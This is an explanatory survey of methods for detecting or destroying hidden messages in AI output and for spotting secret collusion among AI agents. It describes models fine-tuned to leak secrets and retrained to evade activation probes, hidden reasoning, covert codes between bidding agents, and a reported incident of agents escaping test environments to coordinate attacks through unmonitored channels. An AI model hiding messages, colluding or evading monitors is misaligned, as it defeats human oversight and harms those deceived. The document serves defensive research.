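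The model's output also revealed the PIN, although nobody had trained the model to reveal it. The PIN slightly changed the probabilities of the "random" numbers, so someone with a copy of the model could calculate how likely a published list of numbers would be under each candidate PIN. From a single list, Bhardwaj and colleagues identified which of four PINs the model had, or that it had none, 77 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With about 20 lists for each PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, from 10,000 possibilities. They had first discarded every list that contained the PIN or a close copy of it.

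This accidental leak is much slower than a planted one. A PIN has about 13 bits, and a search using about 200 numbers still failed to recover it more than half the time. But because secrets can leak by accident, finding traces of one in a text doesn't prove that someone planted a leak. The effect also varied between models. In a small check with six PINs, the same search recovered one from Phi-3.5-Mini and none from OLMo-2-7B.

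Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and sensitive records out of any prompt whose output outsiders will see. This would also limit planted leaks, without the need to detect them.

### Five more models and a special set of prompts

A follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, June 2026), tested the embedding probe on five leaking models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The secrets were four characters long and could include digits and punctuation, which gave about 81 million possibilities. The models sent about 97 percent of the bits correctly. At that rate, all 32 bits of a secret should be correct about 38 percent of the time, and the measured rates were similar or somewhat higher.

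Westphal and colleagues added a second probe, a small neural network that can pick up patterns a linear probe misses. Each probe missed one model, but together they caught all five:

| Model | Secrets sent without error | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | Caught | Caught |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | Caught | Missed |
| Ministral-8B | 61.5% | Caught | Caught |
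| Qwen3-14B | 51.5% | Missed | Caught |
| Phi-4-14B | 37.5% | Caught | Caught |

Each probe raised an alarm only if its score was above a threshold at every layer tested. The thresholds allowed a 5 percent false-alarm rate at each layer on the base model, so using both probes should wrongly flag a base model at most about 10 percent of the time. Five successes are too few to establish the detection rate, because probes that together caught only 55 percent of such models would still catch five out of five about one time in 20.

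When Westphal and colleagues trained the five models further against the linear probe, all five evaded both probes and still sent 58 to 79 percent of the secrets without error. Gradient-guided embedding has similarly succeeded against image detectors. Making the neural-network probe larger helped only with Phi-4.

The defender could restore detection by changing the test prompts. Ordinary prompts differ in wording as well as subject, and Westphal and colleagues argue that this variation can mask the trace of a secret. They wrote 2,000 prompts that all followed one pattern, beginning "Can you help me", and varied only the task. As they replaced more of the ordinary test prompts with these, the secrets became easier to read in the retrained models. Both probes could then distinguish all five from their base models. The models still leaked at nearly their usual rate, so the new prompts hadn't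 switched the behavior off.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect this result. It divides the activations into a part that reflects incidental wording, $N$, and the remaining part, $R$. Let $H(S)$ be the number of bits in the secret, $\eta$ the number of bits of incidental variation left once $R$ is known, and $\delta$ the number of bits the receiver fails to recover. For a secret that is independent of the prompt's subject, the information about it in $R$ satisfies

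$$I(S;R)\;\ge\;H(S)-\eta-\delta,$$

where all the quantities apply to prompts on the same subject. A random secret of four printable characters has about 26 bits. If the wording leaves 10 bits of variation and the receiver loses 1 bit, at least 15 bits of the secret must be present in $R$. Reducing the variation raises this minimum.

The proof assumes that activations divide neatly into these two parts, which real activations may not do. It also shows only that the information is there. A simple probe might still fail to read it, so the successful test on all five models is important evidence. But the retrained models in that test had not trained against the special prompts, and a sender who expected those prompts could try to prepare for them.

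The base model is still essential even with the special prompts. When Westphal and colleagues changed only the secret and kept the prompt otherwise the same, the base models also revealed a great deal, so the suspect and base models must answer the same kinds of prompts.

### What a defender needs to know

The probe needs access to the model's weights, or at least its activations. The bank in the example has both, but a customer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually has neither. Westphal and colleagues describe detection from outputs alone as an open problem.

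The defender also needs a clean copy of the base model. This is easy to get if the suspect model was fine-tuned from a well-known one and its supplier names the original correctly. If someone built the leak into the model from the start, there may be no clean version to compare it with.

The hardest requirement may be guessing what kind of secret the model leaks. In the experiments, each secret in the prompt had the same label as in the attacker's training data. A bank wouldn't know whether a model leaks passwords, account numbers or customers' names, or which words trigger the leak. If the bank tested random four-letter strings on a model that leaks only account numbers, it might find nothing. It could try many kinds of secret, but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

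False alarms need more study. The thresholds came from unmodified base models, but a bank would be testing fine-tuned models, most of them fine-tuned for harmless reasons. Training a model to copy account numbers accurately into letters, for example, might also make those numbers easier for a probe to read, so the 5 percent rate may not hold for harmless fine-tuned models. Testing several of them would show whether the probe has the same weakness as the output statistics it is meant to replace.

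### Comparing how useful a message is to different readers

A model can also hide information in its own reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee and that some of the properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than the institute expected.

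Anwar and colleagues propose a test that needs neither a sample of normal text nor access to activations. People usually hide a message so that someone can use it, as the prisoners do with their escape plan. A hidden message should therefore help a reader who can decode it more than one who can't.

The test involves two readers. The receiver is the model that may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. The auditor gives both a task with known answers, such as a set of mathematics problems, and measures how well each does with and without the message. Let $X$ be the task, $Z$ the message and $Y$ the correct answer. A function $u$ scores a reader's response, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $\mathcal V$ is the set of ways in which a reader can use the available information, the reader's best average score with the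 message is

$$U_{\mathcal V}(X,Z)=\max_{d\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[u(Y,d(X,Z))\big].$$

The score without the message, $U_{\mathcal V}(X)$, has the same definition with $Z$ left out. The message's usefulness to a reader is the difference between the two scores:

$$I_{\mathcal V}=U_{\mathcal V}(X,Z)-U_{\mathcal V}(X).$$

Anwar and colleagues call the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's the steganographic gap. They also divide it by the receiver's gain, which makes results from different tasks easier to compare:

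$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}},\qquad \tilde\Delta=1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 percent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60. The gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing that by the receiver's gain of 40 gives a normalized gap of 0.75, which means three-quarters of the message's usefulness to the receiver is unavailable to the sentinel.

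This test could in principle detect a message hidden by a provably secure method, because it doesn't look for unusual words. The size of the gap depends on how much the message helps, not on its length. One hidden bit that answers a yes-or-no question can produce a large gap, while a long hidden poem may produce none.

### An experiment with coin flips

In one experiment, models had to work out whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. Anwar and colleagues trained one model to reason normally and another to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A third model could use those codewords or write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model served as the receiver of its own reasoning, with the same or another model as the sentinel. In the table, the two values marked "about" follow from the reported gap and the receiver's gain.

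| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 52 points | about 4 points | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 50 points | about 15 points | 0.70 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 35 points | 34 points | 0.01 |

The gap was near zero when both readers were the same model and large when the sentinel had none of the code. The number of missing codewords doesn't fully determine the gap, since the sentinel lacks two in both the second and third rows, but the gap is much larger in the third. A sentinel that has the meanings of "Sun" and "Moon" can probably infer those of "East" and "West".

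Giving the sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap, because the sentinel worked out the code more often. A monitor should therefore give the sentinel as much reasoning time as is practical before treating a gap as a sign of a hidden message.

The experiment shows that the measure gives sensible results when the experimenters know the code. It is weaker evidence that the measure would detect a well-hidden message, because a person would find it odd to read about the sun and moon in a coin problem. Anwar and colleagues simulated hidden reasoning because they thought current models still had limited ability to produce it.

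### Objections to the usefulness test

The auditor must be able to run the receiver or a good substitute for it. That is possible when a model leaves messages for itself in its reasoning, or when a company controls both communicating agents. It usually isn't possible with the leaking model at the bank, because the receiver is an outsider with a secret key, so the probe is better suited to that case.

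The size of the gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters but not the numbers in solutions to mathematics problems. The sentinel could still use the numbers to find the answers, so the gap on that task was close to zero. When the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being under evaluation, the gap grew sharply as they scrambled more words. An auditor who had tried only the mathematics task would have missed the hidden remarks. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a range of tasks based on specific dangers, but this can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

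A gap can also appear without any hidden message because the sentinel is less capable. In one test, the error went the other way. A weaker sentinel had more to learn, so it gained more from a readable message than the receiver did, and the gap was negative. Comparing several sentinels helps, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of hiding. But in another experiment, sentinels based on GPT-5 had larger gaps than those based on the older GPT-4.1. The receiver was also a version of GPT-4.1, so models from the same family may have been better at reading its code.

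Some harmful signals produce no positive gap because anyone can use them. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. Both the trained model and the original could predict the biased loan decisions from the summaries with about 88 percent accuracy. This isn't steganography under the definition, because the sentinel can use the signal too. A bank would still want to find the bias but would need a different test.

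In practice, nobody can measure the best possible score in the definition, so auditors estimate it by prompting the models. A poor prompt can hide or exaggerate the gap. A receiver might also deliberately do badly on the test. Anwar and colleagues reply that a receiver would look suspicious if it completely ignored a useful message, and that keeping the sentinel secret would make it harder for the receiver to choose a convincing level of failure.

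The test also works only if the message has an effect while the auditor is watching. If a message tells an agent to do something next month, the agent may behave exactly like the sentinel until then. The auditor could store such messages and repeat the test after the agent's behavior changes, but the agent may already have done harm by then.

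## Rewriting messages instead of detecting them

A monitor who can't tell which messages hide something can alter all of them. This makes the monitor an active warden, like the wartime censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" in a telegram. The changes should be small enough for honest correspondents to accept and large enough to destroy a hidden message. If the warden alters everything, nobody has to set a detection threshold or accuse anyone. Another reason to use active wardens is that much of the damage may already have happened by the time people respond to an alarm, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001), which was developing active wardens for computer networks.

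### Scrambled pictures and tidied packets

Senders hide data in parts of a picture where nobody notices a change, so a warden should be able to change those parts unnoticed too. Whitehead tested this in *Towards Eliminating Steganographic Communication* on 26 publicly available hiding programs, including F5. The method collects all the bits where a program might hide data, such as the last bits of the pixels, encrypts them with a random key and puts the result back. The receiver could undo the change if the method flipped every bit instead, even though flipping would alter more of them.

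Whitehead tried three strengths of scrambling. The weakest stopped most of the programs from recovering their messages, and the other two stopped all 26. The pictures looked the same afterward, and scrambling one with two million pixels took less than half a second. But scrambling damaged legitimate watermarks. Of five watermarking programs, four produced marks that survived the weakest setting, three the middle one and two the strongest. The method also protects only against known hiding places, so someone has to update it whenever senders find a new one.

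Recompressing a picture can destroy a hidden message without a list of possible hiding places. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) tested this on 64 AI-generated pictures that carried payloads with error correction. JPEG compression at quality 90 made the receiver fail on 89 percent of them. Quality 70 made it fail on all of them but distorted the pictures more. A failure meant that more than 48 percent of the bits were wrong. Guessing would get 50 percent wrong, so almost none of the payload got through in those cases. With only 64 pictures, the receiver's true success rate at quality 70 could be almost 5 percent.

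More distortion doesn't always give more protection. A slight blur distorted the pictures more than compression at quality 90 did, yet it stopped only 12.5 percent of the messages.

Network traffic needs a different approach. Data crosses the internet in packets, each starting with a header that contains addresses, counters and other fields. A sender can hide data in fields whose exact values don't matter, but a warden can't add random noise to the header, because a wrong address or counter would break the connection. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) instead uses the internet protocols' written rules to decide what a warden can safely change. For example, if the rules leave a field unused, the warden can set it to zero in every packet, which is called normalization.

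Fisk and colleagues introduced the term "Minimal Requisite Fidelity" for a level of accuracy that users accept but that destroys hidden communication. This level depends on human perception for pictures but on explicit rules for packets, so a warden can completely eliminate some hidden channels in packets.

Normalization can still slow honest users. In *NetWarden*, Xing, Morrison and Chen write that existing defenses against hidden network channels all reduce performance. For instance, if a sender hides data in the timing of packets, the warden can delay packets to disrupt the pattern, but the delays also slow honest users' connections.

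AI agents could exchange routine information using forms with fixed fields in a fixed order, which a monitor can normalize much more easily than free text.

### Paraphrasing a model's text

Free text has no rulebook of this kind, but a second model can reword it. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured how much hidden information survives this rewording. In most of the tests, GPT-4 answered a question and hid a random string of bits in the answer. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a receiver tried to recover the string. Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker paraphraser because a stronger one might understand the hidden message and preserve it.

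They tried six hiding methods on 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics questions. If a message has $n$ bits and the receiver recovers it perfectly in a share $f$ of the answers, their estimate of the information that gets through each answer is

$$C=n-f\log_2\frac1f-(1-f)\log_2\frac{2^n-1}{1-f}.$$

A four-bit message that arrives intact one time in 16 counts as zero bits, because random guessing would succeed as often. A 30-bit message that arrives intact one time in 20 counts as about 1.2 bits. The formula treats partly correct messages as failures, but two other estimates of the capacity gave similar results.

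Before paraphrasing, some methods carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Afterward, almost none carried more than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the methods that reduced answer quality the most got more than 1 bit through.

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 32-bit secret like those in *TrojanStego* would need about 11 kilobytes of text, or roughly 1,800 words. This rate would seriously hinder a model trying to leak long documents, but one surviving bit could be enough for a prearranged signal.

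These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones. Roger and Greenblatt warned that a large gap in ability between the sender and the trusted paraphraser could make the defense less effective or lower the quality of the text too much. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that ordinary paraphrasing is not always enough. Telling the paraphraser what kind of signal to remove reduced the share of messages that arrived intact by a further 58 to 72 percentage points, but a monitor often won't have that information.

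A paraphraser can also expose a hidden message instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword reasoning that contained codewords in their coin-flip experiment. They rewarded it when a reader without the code gained almost as much from the text as the model that knew the code, and penalized it when the rewording changed that model's answer. The trained paraphraser nearly closed the gap between the two. This preserves useful reasoning and lets a monitor read it, but the evidence so far comes from a simple code in a simple task.

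To test whether a model hides reasoning, Anthropic has fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the suspect model's original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version. If the first copy performs better, the original wording may have contained useful hidden content. Anwar and colleagues point out that the paraphraser may instead have dropped an ordinary reasoning step. Equal performance doesn't rule out hidden content either, because the content may have survived paraphrasing, or the first copy may have failed to learn how to decode it.

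### A good rewriter behind a weak detector

Rewording everything affects every honest user, so it might be better to reword only suspicious messages. Dimgba and Williams compared the two policies in their StegoGuard-LM experiment. They used the 104 clean answers described earlier and the versions that carried a payload in every token or in synonyms, and added a third version with eight bits in invisible characters. Without the defense, the receiver could read every hidden message perfectly.

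A two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 reworded the text, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts, and a fixed rule deleted invisible characters. In one test, the defense treated every answer. In the others, it treated only answers the detector flagged, with the detector's threshold set either to catch more hidden messages or to keep false alarms near 1 percent. The first three rows show how many of the 104 hidden messages the receiver could no longer fully recover.

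| Answers | Always treated | Sensitive detector | Detector with few false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload in every token | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Payload in synonyms | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Payload in invisible characters | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers treated | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewording was almost perfect against synonyms when it always ran, and almost useless when it depended on the detector with few false alarms. The rewriter was the same in both cases. But a selective defense stops a message only if the detector flags it and the rewriter then destroys it:

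$$P(\text{stopped})=P(\text{flagged})\times P(\text{destroyed}\mid\text{flagged})$$

The detector flagged one of the 104 answers with synonyms, and the rewriter destroyed the message in it. That was only about 1 percent of the messages. A better rewriter could not have helped, because the other 103 answers never reached it.

Reporting only an overall detection rate would have hidden this failure. At the setting with few false alarms, the defense caught half of the hidden messages (156 of 312). It caught every message hidden in invisible characters but almost none hidden in synonyms, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how the defense would perform against a sender who uses only synonyms.

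The sensitive setting did much better but reworded about a third of the clean answers. If one answer in 1,000 hides a message in synonyms, the sensitive setting would have about a 69 percent chance of stopping it and would reword about 336 clean answers. The other setting would reword only about ten clean answers but would have a 1 percent chance of stopping the message. Because hidden messages are rare, nearly all the reworded answers would be clean under either setting.

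A false alarm that leads to rewording a message is usually less serious than one that leads to an accusation, so a monitor can use a low threshold for rewording and a much higher one for investigating the sender.

Dimgba and Williams also tested whether less predictable rewording works better. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) had already described network wardens that change their behavior over time. Randomized rewording showed no clear advantage. Ten of 312 synonym messages survived it, compared with one of 104 for the fixed version.

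A pilot with 48 of the answers tested a sender that could adapt to the defense over four rounds. By the last round, this sender got 19 or 20 bits through, compared with 10 for a sender that never changed its approach. But the gain came from only six or seven of the 48 answers, and no difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The detector had also been trained on many of these answers, so the pilot is poor evidence of how the defense would perform on new text.

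Even in the main experiment, some information could have gotten through when the receiver failed to recover the full message. For answers with a payload in every token, the receiver still extracted some bits after rewording. About 50 percent of those bits were correct after fixed rewording and 54 percent after randomized rewording. The 54 percent would be clearly better than guessing if the bits were independent, but many came from the same answers reworded three times, so we can't tell from it whether any information leaked.

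The experiment used small models and fixed hiding methods, and the payloads hidden in synonyms were tiny. It didn't include provably secure methods, whose proofs cover detection but not whether a message survives rewording. Other methods and rewriters could give quite different numbers, but the results would still depend on the detector, because a rewriter can't change messages it doesn't receive.

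### Meaning, code and exact figures

Average scores can make rewording seem more harmless than it is. In the pilot, the defense reworded 16 of 48 clean answers. Dimgba and Williams compared the answers before and after with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means no difference. The average was 0.987, but that included the 32 answers that hadn't changed. The 16 reworded answers averaged 0.96, and the lowest score was 0.90.

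The same small model did the rewording and supplied the similarity scores, and no people checked the results. A high score also doesn't show that the rewording kept every fact, because changing a dose from 15 to 50 milligrams alters very little of a text but could kill a patient.

How much quality paraphrasing removes depends on the task. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-4 compare original and paraphrased answers with a reference answer. Paraphrasing lowered the scores by 8 percent on general instructions but had little effect on mathematics questions, where a few important steps determine most of an answer's quality. With 2023 models, it also added about 5 percent to the price and 50 percent to the waiting time. Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to do more harm to poetry and other writing where the exact words matter.

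Computer code is harder to reword safely. If two instructions work in either order, their order could carry a hidden bit, but if the order matters, a paraphraser that swaps them may break the program. Telling these cases apart can require a deep understanding of the whole program, which a weaker trusted model may lack. Roger and Greenblatt suggest coding standards that leave fewer optional choices. This resembles what Fisk and colleagues did with packets, because in both cases the rules determine what the warden can change.

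Exact figures pose a similar problem. A warden can round 48.2317 to 48.2 if the reader needs only one decimal place, which removes three digits that could carry about ten hidden bits. But an account number or a cryptographic key can't be changed. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime that a program needs for encryption. Even if the choice of prime looks suspicious, the paraphraser may be unable to produce another suitable one. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing models that don't take such numbers from a standard library.

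Whitehead recommended keeping the original of every altered picture for later analysis. A monitor who rewords AI messages can also keep the originals, both to correct any number the rewriter got wrong and to look for any hidden message the rewording may have destroyed.

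## Hidden messages between AI agents

Agents that work together exchange many messages and act on them by placing bids, calling tools or approving each other's work. An agent can hide information in the wording or timing of a message, the order of two actions, or the choice of which true fact to mention. A monitor therefore has more places to search, but it can also see what the recipient does next.

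Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of a platform where AI agents bid for contracts on behalf of competing firms. Some of the agents secretly agree on who will win each round and at what price, but every bid looks defensible.

The agents need to send very little information. With eight bidders, naming the winner takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. An agent could send one bit through each of three choices: which of two greetings it uses, whether it asks about delivery before payment, and whether it writes in the first or second half of a minute. Rewording the message would remove the bit in the greeting but might leave the other two. The agent could also send all three bits by mentioning one of eight harmless topics, which a faithful paraphrase would preserve.

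Repeated auctions help the operator detect a code if it stays the same. Suppose some feature of a bidder's messages has eight possible values, each standing for a different winner. There are 40,320 ways to map the values to the bidders. If every bidder is equally likely to win, the chance that a given mapping fits ten auctions in a row by luck is about one in a billion. The operator could try every mapping for 1,000 such features, and the chance of any accidental fit would be below 4 percent. But Ghanem expects competent colluders to keep changing their code, and then no single mapping would fit all the auctions.

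*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) gave this problem its name and studied a form of deception in which two or more agents communicate without other agents being able to detect it. Agents can also coordinate secretly without steganography if nobody is watching the channel. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test environments, built unmonitored channels between themselves, and used them to coordinate attacks on outsiders.

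### Reading the agents' activations

Rose and colleagues looked for collusion inside the models. In the main part of their benchmark, NARCBench, a committee of four agents chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In half of the runs, two members have secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel for planning. They kept 50 honest runs and 36 runs in which both colluders coordinated and voted as instructed.

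They trained a linear probe, like the one used to look for a leaked secret, to score how much each agent's activations resembled a colluder's. They then tried five rules for judging the whole group. If four agents score 3.1, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.2, one rule takes the highest score, 3.1. Another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two, which gives 2.6. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using the scores.

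Rose and colleagues applied the probe, without retraining it, to six new kinds of task, including getting a security flaw past code reviewers and promoting a stock. They also tested it on blackjack games in which one agent counted cards and signaled the count to a partner through table talk, using a newly invented code for each of 20 sets of games. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the best and worst of the five rules.

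| Task | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.91 |
| Six new kinds of task | 0.88 / 0.48 | 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.56 |
| Blackjack signals | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.76 | 0.99 / 0.40 |

The probes lost accuracy on the six new tasks, but with the best rule they stayed accurate on the hidden signals in blackjack. A Claude model that read the blackjack transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs, even when given examples from the committees. But the best rule differed between models, and whoever monitors the agents has to choose a rule before knowing which runs involve collusion. With GPT-OSS, the rule that compared activations scored 0.99 on blackjack, while the rule that split the agents into two pairs scored 0.40, worse than guessing.

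On the six new tasks, the best rule for Llama caught only 38 percent of colluding groups at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because there were at most 36 honest runs.

### An instruction or a decision

Every colluder in NARCBench had a secret instruction to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by recognizing the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this with 2,500 committee discussions, some of which included agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained using NARCBench's method couldn't tell colluders from refusers, with an area under the curve of 0.46.

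Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe that treated refusers as honest. Before the committee voted, it caught 86 percent of attempts to collude, while the older kind caught 6 percent, both at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If one committee in 1,000 tried to collude, about one alarm in 13 would be real. But the new probe also relied mostly on the instruction. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the area under the curve for colluders against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Some of this drop may have occurred because the probe's input now differed from its training data.

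For a third probe, they used agents that all had the same prompt and could choose whether to join the scheme. This probe still had an area of 0.73 without the instruction, so activations contain some information about the decision. But at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it caught at most 45 percent of attempts.

An operator who writes all the agents' prompts already knows what instructions they contain, so a probe is more useful when a hacker added the instruction or the goal came from fine-tuning. To test the second case, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned agents to collude without any instruction in their prompts. The probe that relied on instructions still separated these agents from honestly fine-tuned ones, with an area under the curve of 0.995. But at its old threshold, it also flagged 21 percent of runs with honestly fine-tuned agents and 28 percent of runs with ordinary agents.

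The timing of the test also matters. After the vote, flagging every committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option gave an area of 0.990. That rule couldn't be applied before the vote, and reading the discussion didn't help much, because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder had yet argued publicly for the option.

Probes are less reliable when nobody has told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues ran a task in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it to check properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. Three of the five rules did no better than guessing, and the best had an area under the ROC curve of 0.73. It is unclear how many of these agents colluded deliberately rather than just showing poor judgment.

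### Checking who benefits

An auditor can also look at what the agents achieve. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, gave groups of agents a shared task, such as transferring patients between hospitals or dividing up software work. The auditor knows how many points each possible outcome gives each agent, and so can calculate an agent's regret, the points it missed by not making its best choice:

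$$\delta_i=\max_{x_i'}\,r_i(x_i',x_{-i})-r_i(x_i,x_{-i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's actual choice, $x_{-i}$ is the other agents' choices, and $r_i$ is the agent's reward. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected group. If two suspected agents each have a regret of 1 point and the others average 4 points, the advantage is 3.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with groups that had only a public one. They repeated this with 19 models, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to maximize the pair's own reward. A language model also rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

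| Instructions to the pair | Models with a higher coalition advantage | Models whose rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximize the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, even without being told to. Their evidence is weak, since the advantage rose for only 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about one time in three. The pair also had more chances to communicate than the other agents, so any gain may not come from secrecy. In one published example, two agents with ordinary instructions use the channel to avoid choosing the same job, as a good team would.

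Comparing agents' messages with outcomes is more useful. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then made ordinary choices, so an auditor who only read transcripts would overestimate the harm. In other groups, the pair benefited even though the conversation looked innocent. Total performance can also hide collusion. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources could favor themselves while the group did about as well as an honest one. An auditor should therefore watch agents that control shared resources more closely.

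The audit needs every agent's choices, a clear measure of what each outcome is worth, and a suspected group, but not the models' weights. Among eight bidders there are 246 possible groups of two to seven. Testing each of them at a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce an average of about 2.5 false alarms per honest market.

### Replaying a message to an outsider

The partner-outsider test checks whether the exact wording of a message affects its intended recipient more than it affects someone else. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) tried the test in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. Two of the sellers shared a secret code. The second seller was supposed to keep its price if the first seller's message began with S and lower it if the message began with L.

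The test has four steps:

1. The monitor takes the prompt that the second seller received before setting its price, including the first seller's message.
2. It runs the model on this prompt several times and records how often the seller lowers, keeps or raises its price.
3. It rewords the message without changing its meaning and repeats the runs.
4. It does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model without the second seller's private instructions, memory and notes.

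If $p$ gives the shares of each action with the original message and $q$ the shares with the reworded one, the effect of the wording is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|.$$

Suppose the partner lowers its price in 90 percent of runs with the original message and 30 percent with the reworded one, and keeps its price the same in the rest. The effect of rewording on the partner is 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price in half of runs with either message, the effect on the outsider is 0, and the gap between the two effects is 0.6. The test also subtracts the difference that random variation between runs would produce.

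Denamganaï ran ten markets of each kind and compared the test with a language model that read all the sellers' messages and looked for collusion:

| Market | Partner-outsider gap (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, intentions stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
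| Shared bonus and secret code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |

The gap was large only where there was a code. The reader flagged markets with a code less often than markets without one. It had some reason to flag those without one, because sellers talked openly about minimum prices even in markets labeled free of collusion. It never identified the two sellers who were working together.

The test is related to the steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues, which measures how useful a message could be to the partner agent. The test instead measures what the partner does with the message in its own task, so it flags both the agent that sends the code and the agent that acts on it.

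The conditions favored the test. A script wrote the first seller's messages, the experiment used only one model, and the colluders had no information about the test. Rewording almost always changed the first letter, which destroyed the code. The test can't detect a code based on the choice of topic, because rewording preserves the topic and so changes neither listener's behavior. Denamganaï notes that the outsider, as a copy of the partner's model, would also be able to decode any code stored in the model's weights, which would shrink the gap.

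### Agents that belong to different firms

A company that runs all its own agents can in principle use all of these methods, but the operator of the auction platform can't, because Ghanem's bidders belong to competing firms and no firm can inspect another's models. The operator sees messages, tool calls and their timing, and sometimes only some of these.

| Method | What the monitor needs | Obstacle when firms differ |
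|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Every agent's activations while it works | Each firm or its model provider controls them |
| Outcome audit | All choices, and what each outcome is worth to each agent | Bidders keep their costs secret |
| Partner-outsider test | Full prompts, and the ability to run the same model on edited ones | Prompts contain the firm's private instructions |

Some of these obstacles depend more on contracts than on technology. Rose and colleagues point out that a company offering a model over the internet can run probes on it even though its customers can't. If several bidders rent the same model, its provider might see more than the auction operator does, but it wouldn't see the bidders that use other models. The platform could also require firms to keep their agents' prompts and give them to an independent auditor after a complaint. The auditor could then run the partner-outsider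 test if it could run the same models.

Without such arrangements, the operator can still pool evidence from many auctions and look for bidders that behave unusually. Neither method requires access to the models, but a bidder's unusual behavior may simply reflect unusual costs.

### Coordination without a message

Agents can also keep prices high without sending each other anything. Suppose each of eight suppliers learns that its rivals match every price cut within a day. A cut then wins few extra orders and lowers the profit on existing ones, so nobody cuts. Steganalysis can't detect this because there is no hidden message to find.

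Denamganaï's market with a shared bonus and neutral messages is a simple version of this problem. The sellers' interests were aligned, but their messages carried no code, and the gap was correctly close to zero. A reader of the first seller's messages found nothing either. Denamganaï also cites work by Sara Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents based on language models kept prices above the competitive level. Rose and colleagues add that those agents were not explicitly told to collude.

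An outcome audit might detect the harm, since it doesn't depend on messages. But the auditor would need to know what prices would have been under competition, and high prices can also result from high costs. An operator who can re-run the agents can check more directly by blocking their messages and seeing whether prices fall. If prices stay high, the agents don't need the messages to keep them there, and a better detector for hidden payloads won't solve the problem.
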